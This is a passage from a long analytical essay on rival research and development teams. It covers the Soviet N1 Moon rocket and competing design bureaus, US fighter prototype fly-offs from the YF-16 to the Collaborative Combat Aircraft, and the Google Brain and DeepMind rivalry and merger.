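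Limited funding helps explain why the N1 was still failing in 1972, which a late start does not explain. In 1964 the Ministry of Defense cut that year's budget for the launch site from 11 million rubles to 7 million and then to 4 million. Two successive defense ministers opposed flights to the Moon. In an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists, Charles Vick says that the lunar budget rose until 1963 or 1964, stayed almost flat until about 1970, increased once more, and then fell until the program was cancelled. Erickson (2018), in *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race*, notes that the Soviet Union spent about twice as large a share of its economy on space as the United States, but much less in absolute terms.

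The cancelled rockets probably took only a small part of this money. Yangel's R-56 only reached a draft plan, and the UR-700 lasted about a year after approval. Rivalry did more damage by limiting Kuznetsov's access to test stands. Glushko's missile work took up most of the facilities at the main Soviet site for rocket engines, and Kuznetsov got his own late and with little funding. More money in 1964 could not have quickly made up for the lack of stands or of Glushko's experience.

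Still, Glushko's engines might not have saved the N1. The first stage would have needed about as many of them, and engineers would still have had to make them work together. Korolev's bureau decided against the large test stand, and Erickson traces the Soviet habit of testing by repeated launches to the artillery officers who ran the early missile program. Korolev had developed the R-7 that way. Kuznetsov's design had promise but needed more time and testing than he got. His engineers certified an improved engine after the cancellation, and an American company used two of these engines to launch its Antares rocket in 2013, although another probably caused an Antares to explode in 2014.

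Some participants blamed the loss of the Moon race on Korolev's death in January 1966. His successor, Vasily Mishin, had less authority with the ministries. But Korolev had already made the choices that caused the N1 the most trouble, including its engines and the lack of a test stand, and according to Smithsonian magazine he would probably have lost the race anyway. Mishin blamed monopoly, secrecy and political dealing, and wanted open competitions in which independent experts judged the proposals. He had reason to prefer an explanation that did not involve his own leadership. His proposal resembles the Keldysh commission's 1962 review, whose result the losing side ignored.

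The earlier Soviet successes are the best evidence that rivalry between bureaus hurt the program. Korolev had a near monopoly when he launched Sputnik and Gagarin, and the Soviet lead disappeared as competing bureaus entered the field, while the race with the United States continued throughout. However, those first flights used a missile that the armed forces had already paid for, and the N1 had no such customer, so the two periods differ in more than the number of bureaus.

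### Yangel against Chelomei

In the late 1960s Yangel and Chelomei fought over the next generation of intercontinental missiles, each with his own supporters in the leadership. Siddiqi describes a "little civil war" that ended when Brezhnev, unable to decide, funded similar missiles from both bureaus at a cost of billions of rubles. The missiles, which Western governments called the SS-17 and the SS-19, both went into service in the mid-1970s.

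As with Thor and Jupiter, the sponsor got two working missiles when one would probably have been enough. The Moon program had similar patrons and the same indecision but produced nothing that could land. One difference is that the armed forces wanted the missiles and paid for them in full. Another is that neither missile designer needed the other's help, whereas Korolev needed someone else's engines.

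### The second weapons laboratory

In 1955 the Soviet government also created a rival for its nuclear weapons laboratory at the closed town of Arzamas-16, which had built the country's first atomic bomb. It founded the new laboratory, later known as Chelyabinsk-70, in the Urals and staffed it partly from the older one. Arzamas-16 tested a modern two-stage hydrogen bomb that same year, so the new laboratory, like Livermore, did not speed up the bomb's development. But both Soviet laboratories supplied warheads for the country's arsenal, and both still exist.

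Siddiqi calls the nuclear project an exception in Soviet science because it had almost limitless resources and no competition until at least the late 1950s. The second laboratory therefore joined a program that already had working designs and enough money for two teams. Both laboratories belonged to one ministry, which supplied their nuclear materials, and the military wanted what they made. Each could design a complete nuclear charge without the other's cooperation. As in the United States, nuclear tests could settle arguments over designs. Glushko, by contrast, could dispute the 1962 decision for years because it rested on calculations, and the N1 did not fly until 1969.

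## Fly-offs between prototypes in US defense procurement

The US armed services can settle disputes like Glushko's with a fly-off, testing rival prototypes in the air before they award the production contract.

The method has gone in and out of favor. Smith, Barbour and colleagues (1981), in *The Use of Prototypes in Weapon System Development*, a RAND study for the Air Force, count 11 fighter prototypes flight-tested in the late 1940s, four of which led to production. In the 1950s many officials came to see the others as waste. Computers also made engineers more confident in their calculations, so the Air Force began choosing designs on paper and ordering production early. The F-111 fighter-bomber and the C-5 transport, both developed this way, ran far over budget. David Packard, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 1969 to 1971, brought prototypes back, complaining of "excessive reliance on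 paper studies" (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *David Packard pitches prototyping*).

### How a fly-off works

1. The service writes a requirement that describes the mission and roughly how large and expensive the aircraft should be.

2. Companies submit designs on paper, and the service usually pays two of them to build one or two aircraft each.

3. Company pilots make the first flights. Service pilots then put both designs through similar tests.

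4. The service compares the results, along with each company's price and production plans, and makes its downselect.

5. The winner begins full development. It redesigns the aircraft for production and adds equipment that the prototype lacked, such as a combat radar. The loser's contract ends.

The contest ends once both prototypes have flown because the next step, full development and factory tooling, typically takes 20 to 30 percent of a program's total cost. Smith and colleagues estimate that a bare prototype costs 10 to 20 percent as much as full development, so the sponsor can afford two teams until then.

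Test flights reveal unexpected faults while they are still cheap to fix. A company that has built a prototype also knows more about its costs, because it has already bought materials and found suppliers. But testing a prototype without its radar and weapons reveals few of the problems in making them work together. A few hundred flights also reveal little about reliability after years of service.

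Program officials have reasons to avoid testing. Smith and colleagues point out that supporters of a new weapon tend to play down its risks, and that even routine faults give its opponents arguments for cancelling it. A competing company reduces this problem somewhat, because its engineers gain if faults in the rival design come to light.

### The YF-16 and the YF-17

In 1971 Packard invited the services to propose prototypes, which he would pay for from a special budget. The Air Force was then developing the F-15, a large and expensive fighter, and many of its leaders did not want a smaller aircraft competing for the same money. Packard's budget let supporters of a light, agile fighter build a prototype without first persuading those leaders. Smith and colleagues call the Lightweight Fighter program mostly a hedge in case the Air Force later needed something quite different from the aircraft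 it was buying.

The Air Force asked for designs in January 1972, and five companies replied. In April the Air Force gave General Dynamics $37.9 million to build two YF-16s and Northrop $39.8 million to build two YF-17s. The contracts did not hold either company to specific performance figures or design procedures. The program office had a very small staff and relied on each company's wish to beat the other.

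The YF-16 had a single engine, the same model as the F-15's, while the YF-17 had two engines of a new type. The YF-16 made its official first flight in February 1974 and the YF-17 followed in June. The YF-16s made 330 test flights and the YF-17s made 288. During the tests, the Defense Department decided to buy the winner in quantity. Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway also wanted a new fighter and were waiting for the Air Force's choice.

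On January 13, 1975, the Air Force chose the YF-16. It had maneuvered better near and above the speed of sound, had a longer range, and would cost less to operate, partly because the Air Force already had its engine. The four European countries chose it that June. The production F-16 had a larger wing, a longer fuselage, and a more capable radar. The first unit became operational in October 1980.

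Smith and colleagues conclude that the prototypes made this date earlier, mainly because work could start before the Air Force had agreed that it needed the aircraft. General Dynamics could have had the same head start without competing against Northrop. Competition may still have helped, since nearly everyone interviewed for the study agreed that contractors responded better to the program office while they still had a rival.

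The losing design, the YF-17, became the basis for a Navy aircraft. According to the blog Cost Estimator's Corner, Congress wanted the Navy to adopt a version of the YF-16, to save money by having the two services share a design. The Navy held its own competition on paper and in May 1975 chose a design based on the YF-17. McDonnell Douglas, which had experience with carrier aircraft, led the work with Northrop as its partner. The resulting F/A-18 was bigger and heavier than the YF-17 and entered service in 1983. The Air Force's contest gave the Navy a tested design to start from, but the two services did not share an aircraft as Congress had wanted.

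### The F-22 and F-35 contests

In October 1986 the Air Force gave $691 million each to a team led by Lockheed and a team led by Northrop for a new stealth fighter, the Advanced Tactical Fighter. Pratt & Whitney and General Electric competed to supply the engines. Each team built two aircraft, one with each engine, so the Air Force could judge the airframes and engines separately.

Northrop's YF-23 first flew in August 1990 and Lockheed's YF-22 in September. In April 1991 the Air Force chose the YF-22 with the Pratt & Whitney engine. Donald Rice, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that neither design was significantly more maneuverable or stealthy than the other. He based the choice more on his confidence that the Lockheed team and Pratt & Whitney could deliver at their projected cost. The flights had shown that both designs worked, but not which company would manage the next stage better.

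The Joint Strike Fighter program needed a conventional version for the Air Force, a version that could land vertically for the Marine Corps, and a carrier version for the Navy. In November 1996 the Defense Department gave Boeing and Lockheed Martin contracts of about $700 million each to build demonstration aircraft. It barred them from adding their own money so that neither would risk financial ruin trying to win.

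In a single flight in July 2001, Lockheed Martin's X-35 made a short takeoff, flew faster than sound and landed vertically. Boeing had to remove parts from its X-32 to make it light enough for a vertical landing. Boeing had also redesigned the tail of its proposed production aircraft, which therefore differed somewhat from the X-32. Smith and colleagues had warned that changing a design after building the prototype wastes some of the knowledge gained from it. Lockheed Martin won in October 2001, and its aircraft became the F-35.

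| | Lightweight Fighter | Advanced Tactical Fighter | Joint Strike Fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype contracts | April 1972 | October 1986 | November 1996 |
| Competitors | YF-16, YF-17 | YF-22, YF-23 | X-35, X-32 |
| Downselect | January 1975 | April 1991 | October 2001 |
| Winner first operational | October 1980 | December 2005 | July 2015 (Marine Corps) |
| Contracts to downselect | 2 years 9 months | 4 years 6 months | 4 years 11 months |
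| Downselect to service | 5 years 9 months | 14 years 8 months | 13 years 9 months |

In all three programs, the period after the downselect was at least twice as long as the contest. The F-22 was much more complex than the F-16. It also lost much of its urgency when the Soviet Union collapsed eight months after the downselect. The Air Force had once planned for 750 and eventually got 187 for service.

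The F-35 had the worst cost growth. In 2001 the Defense Department expected to pay $233 billion for 2,866 aircraft, or about $81 million each. By 2012 it expected to pay $396 billion for 2,457, or about $161 million each. These figures include inflation, and spreading the development cost over fewer aircraft raised the average cost. The planned dates for the first operational units slipped from 2010–2012 to 2015–2019.

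By then the Defense Department had no second airframe to turn to, and Lockheed Martin knew it, so the department had less bargaining power than in 2001. The engineering problems also arose because the demonstration aircraft in the contest had no combat electronics and did not carry a full load of equipment. By 2004 engineers had found that the vertical-landing version was more than 2,000 pounds too heavy, and the redesign delayed the program. The department also began ordering production aircraft in 2007, months after the first F-35 had flown.

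The F-16 also had no rival after it was chosen, so the loss of a rival does not by itself explain the F-35's overrun. The F-16 was simpler, and its prototypes were closer to the final product. The F-35 program kept some competition for a while, because Congress paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop an alternative engine over the Defense Department's objections. Supporters thought it would hold down Pratt & Whitney's prices. The department said it could not justify spending almost $3 billion more to finish the second engine, and ended the work in 2011.

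### The law that required competition

Before Congress passed its 2009 requirement, a 1991 Defense Department instruction already called for competing prototypes of major systems or their critical parts unless a senior official granted a waiver. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Effectiveness of Prototyping Acquisition Strategies for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (1994) examined six programs and found that poor planning and disregard of existing rules had made prototyping less effective in five. The auditors praised two programs, including the F-22. The official responsible for acquisition policy accepted the finding but rejected most of the auditors' recommendations.

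In September 2007 the Defense Department's acquisition office again pushed for competing prototypes. In a memorandum, it complained that officials were basing decisions largely on paper proposals, and it told programs to plan for competing prototypes up to the start of full development. Congress put a similar requirement into the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. A program could get a waiver if competing prototypes would cost more than they would save over the weapon's life, or if the requirement would prevent the department from meeting critical national security objectives.

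In 2015 Congress repealed the requirement and instead told officials to arrange for competing prototypes "to the maximum extent practicable", or a single prototype if competition was not practicable. In 2017 GAO, Congress's audit office, described the Defense Department's efforts to encourage competition as stagnant and found that more programs had no plans for it than the year before.

The law had some effect while it lasted. GAO's *Prototyping Has Benefited Acquisition Programs, but More Can Be Done* (2017) covers 22 major programs due to start full development between December 2009 and February 2016. Seventeen built some kind of prototype, and 12 used competing ones. Officials from 15 of the 17 said they had built prototypes because the program needed them, while the other two had been told to build them. The five programs without prototypes used existing designs and technologies. One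 of these, for example, was a tanker based on a commercial airliner.

### Effects on time

Smith and colleagues compared Air Force and Navy attack and fighter aircraft developed since 1950 and found that a prototype stage made little difference to total development time. This is evidence against the common objection that prototypes cause delay, but it does not support the idea that a fly-off speeds up a typical program. Smith and colleagues suspected that aircraft with prototypes had fewer faults on entering service and so became useful sooner, but they had no practical way to measure this.

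GAO's figures show how much each program's development cost and schedule had changed from its own plan, which allows a rough comparison of programs that built competing prototypes with programs that took other approaches.

| Approach before full development | Median change in cost | Median change in schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Competing prototypes | +1% (8 programs) | +9% (7 programs) |
| Prototypes without competition | −7% (3 programs) | +14% (2 programs) |
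| No prototypes | −1% (5 programs) | 0% (5 programs) |

The groups are very small. GAO also found that programs with more technical risk did more prototyping, so similar results across the groups could mean that prototypes helped the riskier programs. Still, the three programs furthest behind schedule had all used competition: a control system for GPS satellites (163 percent), the Small Diameter Bomb II (93 percent) and an Army air defense network (38 percent). Officials from the GPS and air defense programs said they would have learned more if their prototypes had been closer to the final system or had tested the main risks better.

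The schedule figures cover only full development. They leave out the time companies spent building and testing prototypes, so they cannot show whether a program reached its users sooner overall.

### Effects on cost

The direct cost of a second prototype varies widely. In the 1981 study, a simple prototype stage could cost as little as 1 percent of the whole program, even with two companies. The Army's transport helicopter contest, which produced the UH-60 Black Hawk, cost much more because both companies built nearly complete helicopters. A prototype stage of that kind can cost almost 10 percent of a program for each competitor. The Army also wrote detailed contracts and kept large program offices, so it relied less than the Air Force on rivalry as a substitute for supervision.

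Programs with prototypes also had less cost growth on average, but Smith and colleagues warned that this might only be because prototypes had led to higher, more accurate first estimates. If a program's estimate rises before the official measurement of cost growth begins, its cost will seem to have grown less, even if the final cost is the same.

GAO found no sign that competition increased the share of development money spent early. Programs with competing prototypes planned to spend 10 to 77 percent of their development money before full development, compared with 50 to 80 percent for those with prototypes but no competition. Some companies also spent their own money to improve their chances of winning. Defense officials credited competition with saving over $100 million on a Navy air and missile defense radar. Officials in that program thought that having three competitors made the companies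 less likely to join forces and leave the government with a single offer.

The statistical evidence on cost is mixed overall, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, although RAND found that large programs with less mature technology seemed to benefit. Another RAND study, *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development* (Drezner, 1992), concluded that firm rules for deciding when to build prototypes were neither possible nor desirable. The 2009 law nevertheless set a firm rule, with exceptions, that lasted six years.

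### Effects on performance

The evidence that competition improves the product is stronger, though most of it comes from the people who ran the programs. Officials in charge of Space Fence, a radar that tracks objects in orbit, told GAO that competition had encouraged the companies to offer more advanced designs and keep refining them. One result was a radar 15 percent smaller than a lower-risk design would have been. The officials said the contractor would not have proposed the smaller design without a chance to demonstrate it.

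Prototypes can also show the sponsor that its requirements are too demanding. The Army's competition for the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a protected truck, revealed that two versions were too heavy for aircraft to carry as planned. The Army dropped the requirement to airlift them in extreme conditions, which it said saved $35,000 a vehicle.

Choosing the better of two designs may matter less than it seems. Smith and colleagues report that in some of the four programs they studied, the tests led the service to a different company from the one it would have picked from the paper designs alone, but they thought the runner-up would probably have been nearly as good. One of the four programs produced the A-10, a close air support aircraft that beat Northrop's YA-9 in a 1972 fly-off. Smith and colleagues saw more value in finding faults early. The two Air Force programs among the four did this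 quickly and cheaply because the companies could change their designs without renegotiating a contract.

### Two winners: the uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force's latest contest is for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out missions with limited human direction. Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, General Atomics and the much younger Anduril competed at first. In April 2024, before any of the competing aircraft had flown, the Air Force kept only General Atomics and Anduril to build and fly test aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*, the other three could still bid for the production contract.

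General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on August 27, 2025, controlled from a ground station. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on October 31. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*, General Atomics started cautiously so it could collect data early, while Anduril used semi-autonomous flight from the beginning. Both aircraft went from concept to first flight in under two years.

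In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. General Atomics stopped flying the type for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix. On June 17 the Air Force ordered production of both the General Atomics and Anduril designs, four months ahead of schedule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the service had invited all five original companies to bid again, and that each aircraft should cost less than about $30 million. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, said the crash did not influence the choice of two companies.

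The contest took two years and two months from the April 2024 contracts to the production decision, seven months less than the Lightweight Fighter's. It is hard to tell how much rivalry contributed to this speed, because the aircraft carry no pilot and are meant to be cheap, the Air Force separated them from the software that flies them, and it wants them quickly because of China. No source identifies a date that one company moved forward because of the other. Having a second company did reduce the program's risk, since a fault in General Atomics' software did not affect Anduril's aircraft.

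Producing both designs resembles the decision on Thor and Jupiter, but this time the sponsor planned for competition to continue. Helfrich said the number each company gets to build will depend partly on how well it delivers "capability at speed and scale". Each therefore has a reason to keep its price down after the downselect, which Lockheed Martin's airframe team on the F-35 did not have in the same form. The Air Force will have to pay for two production lines and probably two sets of spare parts, but a larger fleet makes the expense easier to justify. In June the Air Force wanted more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and by September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

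The speed came partly from ordering production before the tests were complete. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported on December 2 that General Atomics' aircraft had launched an air-to-air missile from inside its body, more than five months after the production decision. If later tests reveal a serious fault, the Air Force may have to modify aircraft it has already bought, as it did with Atlas and the F-35.

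The Air Force is holding a separate contest for the software. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that can sell software licenses to the Air Force over six years. Three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace, received funding in June for a first six-month phase. The Air Force plans to reduce the field after that phase and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. All six must follow a common technical standard that the government owns, so that any company's software can run on either aircraft. The Air Force can still buy from the losing companies later, and it will pay the full license fee only if the software meets the needs of the crews who use it.

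## Google Brain and DeepMind

From 2014 to 2023 one company owned two of the world's leading AI laboratories, Google Brain at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and DeepMind in London. By 2021 both were training large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google's executives did not write a requirement and then pick a winner, as the Air Force does with rival prototypes, and the two laboratories published competing models much as separate companies would. OpenAI, a far smaller company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google merged Brain and DeepMind five months later.

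### Two laboratories under one owner

Brain grew around Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest engineers. Dean and three colleagues discussed those years in a 2026 company video, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Around 2012 the whole Brain team fit into an office for 30 people. When Google was considering buying DeepMind, which then had 55 or 60 employees, Dean flew to London, sat through a long day of talks and asked to see the code. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the merged laboratory, took him through it. People also moved between the two groups. For example, Oriol Vinyals began at Brain and later led work on language models at DeepMind.

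DeepMind worked more from the top down, while Brain let researchers follow their own interests with little supervision, according to *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a Bloomberg article in The Star. DeepMind's leaders would pick a hard goal, such as beating the best human players at the board game Go, and assign people and chips to it. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on the Go program, told Bloomberg that he had plenty of computing power for it.

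DeepMind also wanted to keep its distance from its owner. In 2015 Google reorganized under a parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became Google's sister company instead of one of its departments. Its leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, without success. In the Reuters article *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) reports that Google has gradually reduced the laboratory's autonomy ever since the purchase because it wants DeepMind's AI in more of its products. Alphabet could have combined the laboratories at any time but chose to keep them separate for nine years.

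### Four language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

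In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make their models bigger. With ten times the compute, they recommended training a model 5.5 times bigger on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the field, including both of Google's laboratories, did roughly this.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported DeepMind's test of this advice. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, to find the best model size for each level of compute. Three methods of analysis agreed closely that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training text. To check this at full scale, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four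 times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and also beat a rival model with 530 billion parameters.

| Model | Built by | Paper | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| LaMDA | Google Brain and other Google teams | January 2022 | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
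| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| PaLM | Google Brain and other Google teams | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |

### Did Brain waste its compute on PaLM?

DeepMind published the Chinchilla results at the end of March 2022. On April 4, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced a Google model almost twice the size of Gopher that followed the scaling advice those results contradicted. To some outsiders it looked as if one lab had withheld the results from the other. Under a blog post about PaLM, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, one commenter suggested that DeepMind "may have" let Brain waste millions of dollars' worth of chip time. The commenter also quoted an unnamed Google employee, who said that staff heard about such results from Twitter, like everyone else.

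PaLM was inefficient by DeepMind's standard. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that DeepMind researchers estimated a PaLM with only 140 billion parameters could have matched the full-size model if Google had trained it on three trillion tokens. Judging by parameters multiplied by tokens, the smaller model would have taken almost the same compute to train, but it would have been much cheaper to run. Since Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on equal compute, the smaller model should also have performed better than the real PaLM.

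Brain could also have aimed for the same quality with less compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. By that formula, a model that balanced the two well would have matched PaLM with roughly a quarter of the compute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest model used to fit the formula, which had 16 billion parameters, so the true saving may have been much smaller. Either plan would also have required Brain to collect about four times as much good-quality text.

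It is much less certain that DeepMind's secrecy caused the waste. Brain must have finished training PaLM before announcing it, so it could not have used a paper published six days before the announcement. Only a private warning before the run began would have helped. DeepMind had only recently trained Gopher in the old way, and it needed to train hundreds of small models, and then Chinchilla, to be sure of its answer. The publication dates do not show whether it had that answer before Brain started training PaLM. Brain could also have run the small experiments itself. Apart from the dates, the only evidence that DeepMind withheld its findings is one anonymous remark, repeated secondhand by a stranger.

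Even so, Google could have lost more from poor communication than from dividing its compute. If it had spent the compute for all four models in the table on one model, that model would have had about one and a half times PaLM's compute, not counting the many smaller experiments. DeepMind's finding was probably worth more to Brain than DeepMind's chips, and the laboratories could have shared it in one meeting while keeping separate budgets.

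### Brain's market for chips

Brain also divided its compute among its researchers. Each received credits to buy time on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Anna Goldie, a former Brain member, told Bloomberg that some researchers pooled their credits or borrowed those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation.

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI while it was developing its GPT models, then moved to Google, where he led the work on large language models and helped run Brain. While at OpenAI, he worried every day that Google would be first to build a model like GPT-3, which in 2020 convinced much of the field that scale mattered. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT models are based on, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about a model with a trillion parameters. But in *Why Google failed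 to make GPT-3*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast, Luan said that anyone at Google who wanted to run a giant computing job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work.

Luan thinks Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs. That is easier to say in hindsight, since in 2017 nobody had shown what a very large language model could do. Nelson's advice on parallel research would have favored several cheap trials first. OpenAI roughly did this, building two smaller GPT models before committing to GPT-3. Luan's more useful criticism is that nobody at Brain had the job of moving resources toward the ideas that were starting to work and closing down the others. A market with equal credits is good at starting many small projects but has no equivalent of a downselect.

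Luan had reason to tell the story this way, since it credits OpenAI's victory to the kind of focus he says he brought there, but Dean agrees with him about the problem. Vinyals recalls that in Brain's early days a researcher who ran out of capacity could tell Dean, who would double it by changing a number on an internal website. By the time of GPT-3, one person could no longer fix a shortage that way.

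Divisions inside Brain contributed at least as much to Google's late start in large language models as Brain's rivalry with DeepMind did. Merging the two laboratories would have done little to resolve those divisions if the new organization had kept using the credit market to choose projects.

### Why Google merged them

Dean remembers settling the matter in a half-page memo. He wrote that Google was splitting its best ideas and its compute among research teams that did not really work together. He wanted everyone to work on a single model, Gemini, whose name is Latin for "twins" and refers to the two laboratories. Shazeer, who by 2026 was one of Gemini's leaders, also argued that one unified team was much better than five small ones.

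Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became head of the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, in April 2023. He explained the merger in an interview that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. He said that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects, and that having two groups was "getting complicated". He also called ChatGPT's success a wake-up call. Google had declared a "code red" over it because it feared for its search business.

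Dean and Hassabis were looking back at a decision that had given them leading roles, and neither mentioned anyone who had opposed it. Dean did admit that the merger was organizationally complicated, especially because London and California are eight hours apart. Hassabis's remark is also hard to reconcile with Luan's memory that Google had "all this compute", though Luan was talking about the years before 2020, when the largest training runs were far smaller. By 2023 a leading model needed a much bigger share of Google's chips, which the company also needed for search and its cloud customers.

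Hassabis's remark is a claim about returns to scale, which determine whether splitting a fixed budget slows a program down. The quality of a language model improves smoothly as compute grows, so a laboratory with half the chips can still train a somewhat worse model, whereas a half-built factory is useless. Dividing the budget therefore left Google with two working models that might both be second best. That matters a great deal when customers can easily switch to a competitor's model.

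Google merged Brain and DeepMind just after a shock from outside, whereas Sputnik had led the American government to keep both Thor and Jupiter. Eisenhower's officials could find more money for a second missile, but Google could not quickly get more chips, so its executives had a stronger reason to end the duplication. They could also do so without asking a legislature.

### What the separate laboratories produced

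Hassabis thinks about 90 percent of the modern AI industry rests on technology or discoveries from the two original groups. Nobody can check the figure, and he led one of the groups, but the list of results is long. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two DeepMind researchers a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind's Chinchilla changed how the industry trained its models.

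Some of Brain's open-ended work also paid for itself. *Why did Google Brain exist?*, an essay on the blog Modern Descartes, cites research on better training methods, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Another example is distillation, which transfers the knowledge of large models into a small one. Vinyals and Dean worked on it with Geoffrey Hinton at Brain. They trained 50 specialist models on 300 million images, then compressed them into a single model that was more accurate than one trained directly on the same images. Google now relies on distillation to make its small Flash models, and Vinyals says each new Flash has tended to match or beat the previous generation's larger Pro model.

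Google Brain and DeepMind produced a wider variety of work than a single team with a single goal in 2014 probably would have. Their separation was only part of the reason, because Brain's freedom and DeepMind's patience with long projects both depended on an owner with large profits and no urgent need for results. Google also published much of the work, so its competitors could use it. OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's transformer before Google had a comparable product.

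The merger made it harder to pursue unusual ideas. Andrew Dai, who worked in both the old and the new organization, told Bloomberg that researchers who wanted more compute turned to short-term questions that might improve the next Gemini. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run, and some people gave up their work as a result. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that researchers at top laboratories who join the big training run get compute, promotions and a share of the glory, while those who stay out may get no chips at all.

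Antonoglou left in 2024 because he thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text. He and his co-founder, Misha Laskin, believed that the next major advances would come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The industry soon moved in that direction. Dai left to build models that understand images better. Both men now run startups, so they have reason to describe leaving as the right choice. Still, their projects are examples of what a second laboratory with its own budget might have tried inside Google.

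### Gemini's lead and its delays

Work on Gemini began in early 2023, and Google released the first version that December, eight months after the merger. Gemini 3 gave Google the lead on many tests of AI ability in November 2025. Nolan (2026) writes in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3 beat all its rivals and pushed OpenAI into declaring a code red of its own.

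The merger helped Google catch up, because a single team could use a much larger share of the company's chips. How much it helped is hard to say, because ChatGPT had also made language models Google's first priority, and co-founder Sergey Brin had come back from retirement to work on them. Two separate laboratories with that much attention and money might also have caught up, although according to Hassabis they would have run short of chips. The merged laboratory took two years and seven months to reach first place and held it only briefly.

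In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the next major model would arrive in June. The model missed that date and another in July. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that the model, expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out. By August, Google's strongest available model ranked behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

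Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize writing code. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Competitors were by then building AI agents that write software. The engineer said that several months had passed by the time anyone noticed, and "then it also becomes political".

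Two of Cai's sources inside the company said that limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for areas such as coding. Others said that Google's bureaucracy slowed its releases. Google declined to comment on these claims. If the sources are right, the merger had shifted the competition for chips from laboratories to projects, where it was harder for outsiders to see. A single program can also be wrong about what matters next, and in 2025 Google had no second team that might have prioritized coding.

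The pressure to catch up was hard on the staff. One engineer told Fortune they had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time", and several described burnout. In one week of June 2026, Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Employees gave several reasons for the departures, including rivals' pay offers and frustration at being behind. Unlike earlier moves from Brain to DeepMind, these departures took researchers' knowledge to Google's competitors.

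### Competing with paying customers

DeepMind also had to compete for chips with the rest of Google. The company's cloud division rents out its chips, called TPUs, and the division's contracts for future work had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion by the spring of 2026. Google had also agreed to share its chips with Anthropic and Meta. DeepMind was therefore competing for chips with a laboratory whose models were beating its own. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that three parties wanted every TPU.

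Google said it had a rigorous process for allocating compute to the most important priorities. Pichai has said that the company makes sure DeepMind has what it needs to build leading models, since so much else depends on them. Unlike most sponsors of weapons programs, Google can either use a chip to train Gemini or rent it to a rival. Renting earns income right away and gives Google a stake in the external race whichever laboratory wins. But a researcher with an unproven idea is unlikely to get chips that a customer has a contract to rent.

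Goldie said that Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway, and her startup found about as much elsewhere. She said she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

### The change of leadership in August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day and become its chair, to focus on science and long-term questions. Kavukcuoglu, his deputy, took over as a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. Nobody took the title of chief executive. Dean and Vinyals, Gemini's original technical leaders, left that day to found a startup. Alphabet's share price fell 4 percent.

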